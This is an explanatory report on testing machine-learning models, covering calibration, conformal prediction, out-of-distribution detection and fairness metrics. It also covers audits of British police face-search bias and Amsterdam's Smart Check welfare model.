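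Fleiss' kappa measured agreement between scanners on the final label, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 the agreement expected by chance. It ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85 depending on the model and task, and neither larger nor newer models were reliably better. A high kappa can also be misleading. Only 8.8% of the patients were positive for the biomarker HER2, and a weak model trained on everyday photographs had fairly high agreement on it, probably because it mostly predicted negative.

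Results were more encouraging in *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025), where three models gave most slides the same grade on three scanners, and most differences were of one grade. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reports that some pathology models also performed well with different stains and scanners, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied stains. But *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) found weaknesses in all 20 models it covers.

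Performance can fall sharply when the patients change as well. *NeuroPlast* describes a model trained on chest X-rays of children in Guangzhou. On images from Qatar and Bangladesh, its accuracy fell from 97.9% to 79.5%. It still detected 99.4% of pneumonia cases, and its AUC was 0.949, but it correctly identified only 59.4% of normal images. A skin cancer model trained in Vienna detected 45.2% of melanomas there and 18.6% in Barcelona. Some models lose less. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* lists a chest CT model whose AUC fell only from 0.91 to 0.90 on outside data, although its sensitivity fell from 87.9% to 83.4%.

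Many developers never test their models on outside data. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, only 18.8% of the reviewed studies did so.

### Calibration

Thiringer and colleagues compared predicted probabilities between scanners rather than with the patients' true diagnoses. Their result still matters for calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model gives the same slides different average probabilities when two different scanners are used, it cannot be calibrated on both.

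The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 500 | 95% | 91% | 4 points |

ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

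0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 6 points

Errors inside a bin can cancel out. Suppose a bin contains 100 answers with 72% confidence, of which 88 are correct, and 100 with 88% confidence, of which 72 are correct. The average confidence and the share correct are both 80%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although every stated confidence is wrong by 16 points. Narrower bins would reveal these errors, but each would hold fewer answers, which makes the ECE noisier. If a perfectly calibrated model always states 80% confidence and its bin holds only ten answers, its ECE would be about 10 points by chance. Two ECE figures are therefore hard to compare unless the testers used the same bins and similar numbers of answers.

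The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of an event and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. It needs no bins, and a lower score is better. If the event is "the answer is correct", the 200 answers in the example have a Brier score of 0.179. If the two confidence levels are swapped so that each matches the true rate, the score falls to 0.154.

The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell cases apart, and a useless model can get a low score. If 5% of scans show a tumour, a program that assigns every scan a 5% chance of a tumour has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero and a Brier score of 0.0475. A hospital should compare a model's score with that of such a program on the same patients.

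A model's score at a new hospital depends partly on the mix of patients there. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) measures the Brier score separately for outside patients who resemble those in the development data. This helps to show whether a poor score comes from bad predictions for familiar kinds of patients or from the presence of unfamiliar ones.

### Conformal prediction

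Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of possible labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works with any model, even a badly calibrated one:

1. Set aside n labelled scans that the model did not train on. Suppose n is 99.
2. Give each scan a calibration score, for example 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. A high score means the model did badly.
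3. Sort the scores and find the quantile q, which is the k-th smallest score, with k = (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. Here k is 90. Suppose the 90th score is 0.7.
4. For a new scan, keep every label whose score would be q or less. In this case, that means every label with a probability of at least 0.3.

A scan with probabilities of 95% for "tumour" and 5% for "healthy" gets the single label "tumour". One with 60% and 40% gets both labels, and the hospital can send it to a radiologist.

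The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new scan comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its correct label is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case the set contains that label. The proof makes no assumption about how the model works.

The 90% guarantee is an average over all patients. If 5% of scans show a tumour, the prediction sets could leave out "tumour" for all of those scans and still contain the right label 95% of the time. Calibrating separately on tumour scans and healthy scans gives a guarantee for each group, but requires enough labelled tumour scans.

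The guarantee fails when new data differ from the calibration data, because the new score is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. Suppose 75 of the 99 calibration scores were 0.5 or less, and a new scanner raises every score by 0.2. Only scans that would have scored 0.5 or less now stay within the limit of 0.7, so coverage falls from 90% to about 75%. The sets look the same as before, so the radiologist can't tell from them that coverage has fallen. The hospital can restore the guarantee by recalibrating with labelled scans from the new device. If only the mix of patients has changed, it can reweight the old calibration scores, provided it knows how the mix changed.

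### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is meant to identify inputs unlike the training data before anyone relies on the model's answer. A detector scores how unfamiliar each input is, using a measure such as 1 minus the model's highest probability, or the distance from the training examples in the model's internal representation. The tester runs the detector on familiar and unfamiliar data and calculates an AUC, which here is the probability that an unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a familiar one.

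Testers often also report the false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate (FPR95). They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then measure the share of unfamiliar inputs it accepts. If it accepts 300 of 1,000 unfamiliar scans, FPR95 is 30%. If 100 of the next 10,000 scans are unfamiliar, this detector would flag about 70 of them, along with 495 familiar scans, so only about one in eight flagged scans would be unfamiliar.

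The score also depends on what the tester counts as unfamiliar. A photograph of a foot is easy to separate from chest scans, but a chest scan from a new device may be hard. The model may also still get an unfamiliar scan right. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) therefore compares shift scores for whole batches of images with the model's drop in AUC on those batches, and concludes that a shift in the inputs can serve as an early warning. A hospital still needs some correct labels to confirm that performance has dropped.

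### Looking for causes with AIR

A drop in performance can have several causes, including a change in how people label the data. Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, studied models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions, using data from four centres and seven annotators. Most of the drop came from differences in labelling when the annotator changed, and from differences in imaging when the centre changed.

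The Software Engineering Institute's AI Robustness tool (AIR) looks for causes in tables of named variables. *Using end-to-end Causal Inference to Assess AI/ML Classifier Health* (Testa, 2024) demonstrates it on a classifier that predicts whether a drone mission will obtain its images. The classifier's predictions suggested that the drone's starting base, Home or Away, made little difference.

An invented example shows how a classifier could learn this wrongly:

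| | Easy missions | Hard missions | All missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 27 of 30 succeed (90%) | 36 of 60 succeed (60%) | 63 of 90 (70%) |
| Away | 48 of 60 succeed (80%) | 15 of 30 succeed (50%) | 63 of 90 (70%) |

The Home base does 10 points better on both kinds of mission, but it flies more of the hard ones, so the two bases' totals are equal. A classifier that ignores difficulty would learn that the base has no effect. An ordinary test on more missions with the same mix would support that conclusion, because the same correlation holds in those missions. The error would show only when a planner moved missions between the bases.

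AIR tries to find such errors in advance. The user supplies the data, the classifier, and a file that ranks the variables by which can affect which. For example, temperature can affect ice on the wings, but not the reverse. AIR uses the data and this file to draw a graph of likely causes, then uses the graph to pick two sets of variables to adjust for, as one would adjust for difficulty in the table. It estimates the effect of the base on success with each set, calculates a confidence interval for each estimate, and compares the classifier's predicted effect with both intervals.

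The classifier passes if its figure lies inside both intervals. If the figure lies outside one, AIR suggests checking the variables behind that interval. A figure outside both indicates significant bias. This was the result in the drone demonstration, where AIR identified the region's sensitivity and the mission's urgency as variables to examine before retraining.

These estimates depend on the accuracy of the graph. If mission difficulty affects both the choice of base and the result, but nobody recorded it, both intervals may be wrong in the same direction. AIR could then flag a sound classifier or pass a biased one. Testa called the tool a work in progress. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI Tool Helps Federal Agencies Detect AI Bias and Build Trust*, it is free and open-source, and the institute is looking for defence partners to try it. Neither account reports how often AIR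 is right when the true effect is known, so AIR's warnings are better treated as reasons to investigate than as proof of bias.

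## Fairness metrics and why they conflict

To measure fairness, testers count a model's right and wrong answers separately for each group of people.

### One table per group

Suppose a court uses a model that labels defendants high-risk if they seem likely to reoffend, and a tester later finds out who did. The counts for two invented groups of 600 people are:

| | High-risk, reoffended | High-risk, did not | Low-risk, reoffended | Low-risk, did not |
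|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 210 | 140 | 90 | 160 |
| Group B | 126 | 84 | 54 | 336 |

The base rate, the share of a group who reoffended, is 50% in group A and 30% in group B. The common group fairness metrics all come from these eight counts:

| Metric | What should be equal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic (or statistical) parity | Share labelled high-risk | 58.3% | 35% |
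| Equal opportunity | Share of reoffenders labelled high-risk | 70% | 70% |
| Equalised odds | As above, plus share of non-reoffenders labelled high-risk | 70% and 46.7% | 70% and 20% |
| Predictive parity | Share of high-risk people who reoffended | 60% | 60% |
| Calibration within groups | Share who reoffended at each score | 60% if high, 36% if low | 60% if high, 13.8% if low |

The model satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity but fails the other three.

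Demographic parity is the idea that groups should share a benefit or burden equally. According to Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, it is practical because it needs no record of who would actually have reoffended or repaid a loan, and many legal frameworks use it. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

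Equal opportunity requires that people who qualify for something have the same chance of getting it in every group. For example, loan applicants who would repay should be equally likely to be approved whatever their group, and so should pupils who need extra tutoring be equally likely to get it. Equalised odds also requires the false alarm rate to be the same across groups, so that defendants who would not reoffend are equally likely to be labelled high-risk.

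Predictive parity matters to the judge because it makes a high-risk label equally strong evidence against defendants from either group. Calibration extends this to every score. In the example, a low-risk label means a 36% chance of reoffending in group A and a 14% chance in group B, so a judge who reads it the same way for both groups will misjudge the risk for at least one of them.

### The four-fifths rule

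Testers report a failure of demographic parity as a difference or a ratio. In the example, the demographic parity difference is 23.3 percentage points. The disparate impact ratio usually compares rates of the favourable outcome, which here is a low-risk label. Those rates are 41.7% and 65%, so the ratio is 0.64.

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US agencies adopted in 1978. Mondaq's *EEOC Takes On Title VII And AI* calls it a rule of thumb and reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has warned that an employer who passes it may still be breaking the law.

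The result of a fairness test can depend on whether it compares two groups' rates by ratio or by difference. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) lists both as ways to relax the requirement that the rates be strictly equal. If an employer hires 2% of one group and 1% of another, the difference is one percentage point but the ratio is 0.5. The ratio of the rejection rates, 98% and 99%, is 0.99. A report should therefore state which outcome the ratio compares.

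The rule's legal basis is weakening. In June 2026, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that on 16 October the EEOC submitted for White House review a final rule that would withdraw the guidelines' interpretive parts. The EEOC's guidance on AI in hiring is also no longer on its website, according to National Law Review. Title VII still allows claims about unequal effects, so employers still have a reason to measure them. Outside employment, the 0.8 threshold is only a research convention.

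### Fairness to individuals

Group metrics do not guarantee fair treatment of any one person. Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2012, requires a model to give similar people similar predictions. Somebody has to decide which people count as similar, and that decision may be as contentious as choosing a group metric.

Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same decision had they belonged to another group. Changing only the group recorded in the data is a poor test of this, because group membership can also affect someone's school, address or work history.

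A model can also treat groups differently and still produce equal selection rates. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes how a model might favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the effects cancel out. A second model can detect this by predicting each person's group from each feature's contribution to the first model's decision. If its predictions are better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently.

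### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016, journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score from 1 to 10 that US courts used to estimate the risk that a defendant would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have a low-risk score. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the score satisfied predictive parity, and other researchers found that it was calibrated.

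Chouldechova analysed 6,150 defendants from ProPublica's data and found that both sides' figures were correct. She also showed that if a score satisfies predictive parity, its error rates will differ between groups whenever their base rates differ.

Let p be the base rate, FPR the share of non-reoffenders labelled high-risk, FNR the share of reoffenders labelled low-risk, and PPV the share of high-risk people who reoffend. In a group of N people, pN reoffend and the model correctly labels pN(1 − FNR) of them high-risk. For each correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong labels by the (1 − p)N people who did not reoffend gives

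FPR = (p/(1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV)/PPV) × (1 − FNR)

In the example, PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.3 in both groups, so the last two factors multiply to 0.467. The first factor is 1 for group A and 3/7 for group B, so the false-positive rates must be 46.7% and 20%. A developer can choose which two quantities to equalise, but the third will then differ:

| Equal in both groups | What differs | Group A | Group B |
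|---|---|---|---|
| PPV 60%, FNR 30% | FPR | 46.7% | 20% |
| FPR 20%, FNR 30% | PPV | 77.8% | 60% |
| PPV 60%, FPR 20% | FNR | 70% | 30% |

In the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With equal PPV and FNR, the false-positive rate for black defendants would be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The observed gap was wider, partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of black reoffenders. Some critics said ProPublica's cutoff of 4 for "high-risk" was too low, but Chouldechova also found a large gap at 7.

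The formula helps to show who is harmed, though it does not determine which metric a court should use. If defendants labelled high-risk were detained for 12 months and others for 2, non-reoffenders would be detained for an average of 6.7 months in group A and 4 months in group B. If a high-risk label brought help instead of a penalty, the same false-positive rates would do much less harm.

The base rates may also be biased. They come from recorded reoffending, so if police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between the groups' rates reflects policing.

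Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar theorem for scores between 0 and 1. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate. Suppose reoffenders have an average score of u in both groups and non-reoffenders an average of v. Then p = pu + (1 − p)v in each group, and subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

p_A − p_B = (p_A − p_B)(u − v)

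If the base rates differ, u − v must be 1, so every reoffender scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. The score then predicts perfectly. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) points out that researchers studying educational and employment tests had found similar conflicts in the 1960s and 1970s.

### How far the conflict reaches

Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds too. If a model labels a share TPR of reoffenders and a share FPR of non-reoffenders high-risk in both groups, the difference between the groups' selection rates is

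(p_A − p_B) × (TPR − FPR)

This is zero only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, which would mean the label carries no information. Bargh and colleagues give an example of a bank that preselects mortgage applicants. In the example, 33% of experienced workers would repay on time, compared with 10% of young workers. The bank's model satisfies both metrics, but only because it selects 30% of good and bad risks alike in both groups, which is no better than a random draw. If the model instead selected 80% of those who would repay and 20% of the rest, it would select 40% of experienced applicants and 26% of young ones. Bargh and colleagues therefore recommend checking base rates before enforcing statistical parity.

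All these results concern exact equality, and few regulators would insist on that. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, calculated what happens if FPR, FNR and PPV may each differ by up to 5 percentage points. They found many workable combinations when base rates differ by less than 20 points. For example, with base rates of 50% and 40%, a model could have:

| | PPV | FNR | FPR |
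|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate 50% | 80% | 35% | 16.3% |
| Base rate 40% | 75% | 30% | 15.6% |

It is harder to say how often a developer could build such a model. Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for groups of people whose selection would meet all three conditions. They often found one, but the search used the true outcomes. A model has to predict those outcomes from other information and may be unable to make the same selection. The search could also fail when the difference in base rates was small. On a Ukrainian-language test with base rates of 4.3% for female students and 10.7% for male students, it found no suitable selection of any size.

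Matsui Smola and Smola give a limit that applies to any binary classifier. Let ε be the gap in selection rates between two groups, and ρ the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR. Then in each group

|TPR − FPR| ≤ (ε + ρ) / |p_A − p_B|

If the base rates differ by 20 points and ε and ρ add up to 10 points, TPR can exceed FPR by at most 50 points. If the base rates differ by only 5 points, the same tolerance imposes no limit. The conflict is therefore severe when groups have very different base rates and may hardly matter when their base rates are similar.

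Their main result, the Pokémon theorem, concerns lists of fairness criteria, many of which compare the average of some quantity in two groups. However many such averages match, the groups can still differ in some other way that another criterion will detect, even when base rates are equal. For example, two groups can have the same average income, and even the same spread of incomes, while the distributions have different shapes.

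The theorem is a good reason to distrust a vendor who calls a model "fair" because it passed five tests. But its standard is very demanding, because any difference between the groups' data counts as potential unfairness, and many differences may be harmless. The remaining difference can also shrink quickly. On the COMPAS data, it was too small to measure after the two most informative criteria. However, those criteria came from a mathematical analysis of the data, and the criteria a tester would usually choose may work less well.

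### Trials of repair

Developers can try to reduce a disparity by reweighting or resampling the training data, adding a fairness condition to training, or adjusting the finished model's outputs. Adjusting outputs is often the only option for a buyer who cannot retrain the model. The usual method sets a different score threshold for each group. This requires data on each person's group, and it can treat two people with the same score differently because of their groups, which the law may forbid.

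Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested this method with ThresholdOptimizer from the open-source toolkit Fairlearn. The trial covered eight evaluations in areas such as criminal justice, lending and healthcare, with two or three models in each. The method reduced the demographic parity difference in 9 of the 14 cases that started above 20 points and increased it in 3 of the 4 that started below 5 points.

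Most of the failures at the high end came from tiny groups. The COMPAS test set included seven Asian defendants and one Native American, and the metric is the gap between the highest and lowest group rates, however small the groups are. For one model, the gap appeared to grow from 54.5 to 71.4 points, but among groups of at least 30 people it fell from 38.5 to 18.7 points. With this minimum size, the method succeeded in 13 of the 14 cases. The remaining failure disappeared when Narla chose the thresholds on data that the model had not trained on.

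The evidence is weaker that repair harms models that are already nearly fair. The four cases came from only two datasets, and in one of the three failures the gap grew by 0.1 points. In the clearest failure, on farm loans, the gap between types of business rose from 0.9 to 3.1 points.

A model's fairness score can also improve while its predictions get worse. One loan model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. After a repair to make it fairer, the ratio was 0.97, but the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, twice the true rate. Narla notes that the repair also changed the kind of accuracy the thresholds were meant to maximise, so the fairness condition may not be the only cause of the excess predictions. Testers should report each group's selection rate along with the ratio.

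Narla's trial, like most, treats the recorded outcomes as correct. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when those outcomes are wrong, using an experiment in which researchers had sent 40,208 invented résumés to 13,371 job openings. The résumés varied the applicants' ages but kept their qualifications comparable. Employers called back 19% of younger applicants and 14% of older ones, which is good evidence of discrimination.

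Sariola and colleagues trained models to predict callbacks, then tried a common fix that removes rejected older applicants from the training data until older and younger applicants have the same callback rate. They subtracted the false-positive rate for older applicants from the rate for younger ones, so a positive figure means the model favours younger applicants. The random forest trained on the adjusted data scored −3.1 points when measured against the employers' actual decisions, so it seemed to favour older applicants slightly.

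They then corrected the test labels. They estimated how much being younger changed each applicant's chance of a callback, and used these estimates to choose which decisions to reverse until both groups had equal callback rates. Against the corrected labels, the same random forest scored +4.2 points, so the original test had shown its bias in the wrong direction. A neural network scored +9.5 against the corrected labels.

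Training on corrected labels as well reduced the random forest's gap to 1.7 points. This result probably overstates how well the method works, because Sariola and colleagues corrected the training and test labels with the same procedure. The models were also weak, with AUCs below 0.6, and nobody knows which individual applicants deserved a callback. The experiment is still strong evidence that equal callback rates in the training data do not make a model fair, and that testing a model against biased decisions can miss its unfairness.

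### Small groups and missing labels

Narla's tiny groups illustrate a general problem with fixed thresholds, which don't account for group size. Suppose a model selects half of all applicants regardless of group. It still has about a 13% chance of selecting fewer than 8 people from a group of 20, which would fail the four-fifths rule if the comparison group's rate is 50%. With ten such groups, the chance that at least one fails is about 76%. In groups of 10,000, selection rates of 50% and 42% would pass the rule, although a gap that size is almost certainly not due to chance.

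Ferrara instead treats a fairness audit as a statistical test that depends on group size, using a standard significance test for large groups and a Bayesian analysis for small ones. The method also identifies groups too small for the data to reveal a disparity of a given size. For these groups, a tester should report an inconclusive result rather than a pass.

Overall figures can hide how a model treats small groups. HRD's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* describes a study of four million applications in which a hiring tool could pass overall while screening out Black and Asian candidates for particular jobs. Dividing people by combined attributes, such as race and sex, can also worsen the mathematical conflict between fairness metrics. Bell and colleagues prove that base rates differ at least as much between the combined groups as between the original ones.

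Testers often don't know who belongs to which group. National Law Review reports that an EEOC proposal would end rules that require employers to keep data on applicants' race, sex and ethnicity. Together with a plan to end another reporting duty, this could remove the main federal requirement to collect such data.

Testers can guess a person's group from other information, such as a name or address, but wrong guesses tend to hide disparities. Suppose an employer hires 60% of one group and 40% of another group of equal size, a ratio of 0.67. If a quarter of the guesses in each group are wrong, and the errors are unrelated to who gets hired, the apparent rates are 55% and 45%. The ratio rises to 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule. Wrong guesses can also make it harder to correct a model. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (Boddupalli, 2026) cites 2020 work by Pranjal Awasthi and colleagues,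 who found that adjusting outputs to achieve equalised odds works much less well when group labels contain errors.

Withholding group information from the model does not reliably solve the problem either, because other data can stand in for it. Boddupalli studied a loan-default model that is about equally well calibrated for all income groups. The model caught 72.8% of defaults by low-income borrowers but only 56.0% of those by high-income borrowers, a gap of 16.9 points. Without income as an input, the gap was 7.5 points. It fell to 3.6 points when the interest rate was also removed, which human underwriters had set partly on their own view of the risk. Boddupalli attributes most of the remaining gap to loan size and home ownership.

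Bias may not explain all of this gap. Judging by Narla's figures for the same lender, the poorest quarter of borrowers defaulted about 1.4 times as often as the richest. When default rates differ this much, a well-calibrated model with a single threshold will usually catch a larger share of defaults in the group that defaults more often.

### Toolkits

Three open-source Python toolkits calculate most of these metrics:

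| Toolkit | What it computes | What it can repair | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) | Many group metrics and some for individuals | Training data, the training process and outputs | Version 0.6.1 dates from 2024 |
| Fairlearn | Almost any performance metric by group, with differences and ratios | The same three stages, with fewer methods | Version 0.13.0 ran with scikit-learn 1.9.1 in Narla's 2026 trial |
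| Aequitas | Selection and error rates by group, compared with a reference group | Mainly an audit tool, though version 1.0 added repair methods | Version 1.0 dates from 2024 |

Fairlearn is the easiest choice for a team that already uses scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library. AIF360, which began at IBM, is better for comparing many repair methods. Aequitas, from the University of Chicago, suits an auditor who has only a table of predictions, outcomes and groups. The Aequitas "fairness tree" is a series of questions that helps users choose a metric.

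Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer needs particular care because it can make decisions partly at random. Narla got different results from identical runs until fixing the random seed in the prediction step. In real use, two identical applicants could receive different decisions, which would be hard to explain to the one who was refused.

AIF360 and Fairlearn also evaluate a model at a single point in time, so teams have to schedule repeated checks themselves. Narla built a monitor that adds up small excesses in the demographic parity difference and raises an alert when the total passes a limit. It flagged nine of the 21 repaired models almost immediately, because the repair had never brought their gaps below 10 points. The later changes it detected were simulated, so its performance on a real system is unknown.

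## Fairness audits of systems in use

A fairness score from a test set does not account for the threshold staff choose when they run a model, the people they run it on, or how staff use its output. Audits of systems in use try to cover these factors. Well-documented examples of audited systems are a face-search system used by British police and a welfare model built by the city of Amsterdam. New York City law requires audits of hiring tools.

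### Face searches in the Police National Database

British police use face recognition to identify people in footage from CCTV, phones and doorbells. An operator submits a picture of the unknown person, called the probe, and an algorithm from the German company Cognitec compares it with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The algorithm gives each photograph a similarity score and returns the best matches as candidates. If police set a match threshold, it returns only candidates that score above it. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports about 25,000 searches a month.

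The Home Office, the ministry that procured the algorithm, commissioned a test from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), a British measurement institute. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (December 2025) uses two measures. The true-positive identification rate is the share of searches that return the right photograph when the person is in the database. The false-positive identification rate is the share of searches that return at least one candidate above the threshold when the person is not in the database.

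NPL used pictures of 401 volunteers, who came from acting agencies and the police cadets, and a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs, balanced by sex and ethnicity. With no threshold, the right photograph came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, and accuracy was almost identical for every group. The disparities appeared in 3,914 further searches for volunteers who were not in the database:

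| Match threshold | True positives, everyone | False positives: white | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false-positive rate for Black subjects is about 140 times the rate for white subjects. At 0.70 it is about 4 times as high, but the difference grows from 5 percentage points to 39. Lowering the threshold therefore reduces the ratio even though many more people are wrongly matched. The ratio of 140 is very imprecise, because the white rate of 0.04% has a standard error of 0.04%. The disparity itself is well supported, because a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tests.

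Raising the threshold to 0.90 removes the false positives but exposes a different disparity, as the algorithm then finds 97.9% of Asian subjects, 91.3% of white subjects and 86.9% of Black subjects.

A false match mainly affects the person in the custody photograph, who may become a suspect. NPL therefore calculated who would appear as the top false candidate if the probes had the same demographic mix as police arrests. In this calculation, Black women made up about 1% of the people searched for but 9% of the top false candidates at a threshold of 0.70. White men made up 69% of the people searched for and 29% of the top false candidates.

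The test was easier than police work. Its pictures were mostly of good quality, whereas CCTV footage often is not. The real database is also about a hundred times larger, so each search has many more chances to find a stranger who looks similar. The false-positive rates in use could therefore be much higher than those in the table.

### The raised threshold and its reversal

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, because the share of searches with a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The council restored the old threshold in November 2024. Its lead for the database said in a statement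 carried by DESIblitz that this was to protect the public from people who could cause harm.

The fall from 56% to 14% is hard to interpret. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced the share of true matches found by only about 7 percentage points. If police images resembled the test images, most of the lost leads would have been false. But true matches from poor CCTV images may score lower, in which case the higher threshold would also have removed many correct identifications. Counting how many of the old leads were correct would show which happened, but the police inspectorate later found that forces often lacked the information to judge how well the searches worked.

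The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police use. The Home Office has said the police setting finds over 99% of people who are in the database. If that figure comes from NPL's test, the threshold is probably about 0.80 or lower, which is where the large disparities begin.

Responding to the test, the Home Office said the algorithm was more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It stressed that a trained operator and an investigating officer look at every potential match, and that a match is intelligence rather than evidence. It also asked the police inspectorate to investigate and announced a replacement algorithm from the company Idemia.

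A later case suggests that the human check is weaker than the Home Office implied. In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, for a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that police held him for almost ten hours, although he says the man in the footage looked about ten years younger. His photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021. Thames Valley Police admitted to him that bias in the technology may have led to the arrest, but denied that the arrest was unlawful and said officers had relied on their own visual comparison. The case shows that a false match can get past the officers who are supposed to catch it, but a single case cannot show that the disparity was to blame, since the algorithm sometimes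 matches people wrongly in every group.

The inspectorate reported later in 2026 that investigators did not always look for other evidence before acting on a match, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. In a Home Office survey of 779 users of the database, about a third were wrong or unsure whether a match counts as legal evidence of identity. The inspectors could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests, probably partly because records were poor. Forces must audit 1% of their searches, but LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that 22 forces sent an incomplete return or none, and seven had not appointed an auditor.

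The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that the replacement algorithm made no errors of either kind, for any group, in laboratory tests at thresholds between 3052 and 3981 on Idemia's own scale. Outside that range, differences between groups reappear. The tests used the same 401 volunteers, including 60 Black women. Even with no false matches among those 60, the algorithm could still wrongly match up to about 5% of Black women. The Home Office expected to test the algorithm in operation in early 2026, but Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that police will get it in 2027. Until then, they are still using Cognitec's algorithm.

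### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare office wanted a model to pick out applications that needed investigation, which caseworkers did by hand. The office aimed to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias. Investigators could demand bank statements from flagged applicants, summon them and visit their homes, though a flag did not in itself mean refusal.

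Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reconstructs the project from the city's code, documents and results. The model, Smart Check, was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose workings people can inspect. It calculated a risk score from 15 inputs and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The inputs did not include an applicant's gender or ethnic background, though the designers knew that some inputs might stand in for them.

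The original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differently by every measure that Lighthouse Reports calculated:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of flagged applicants | 39.6% | 33.3% |

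By the last measure, the model treated Dutch applicants worse. The city chose to equalise the second measure, the false-positive share, across groups. It argued that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so all groups should share that burden equally. It rejected the last measure as too focused on the model's efficiency.

A drawback of the city's choice is that two groups can have the same false-positive share but different false-positive rates (the third measure). The share equals the rate multiplied by the proportion of the group with nothing to investigate, which was about 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group, then among those with nothing to investigate, 26% of Dutch applicants and 35% of non-Dutch applicants would have been flagged.

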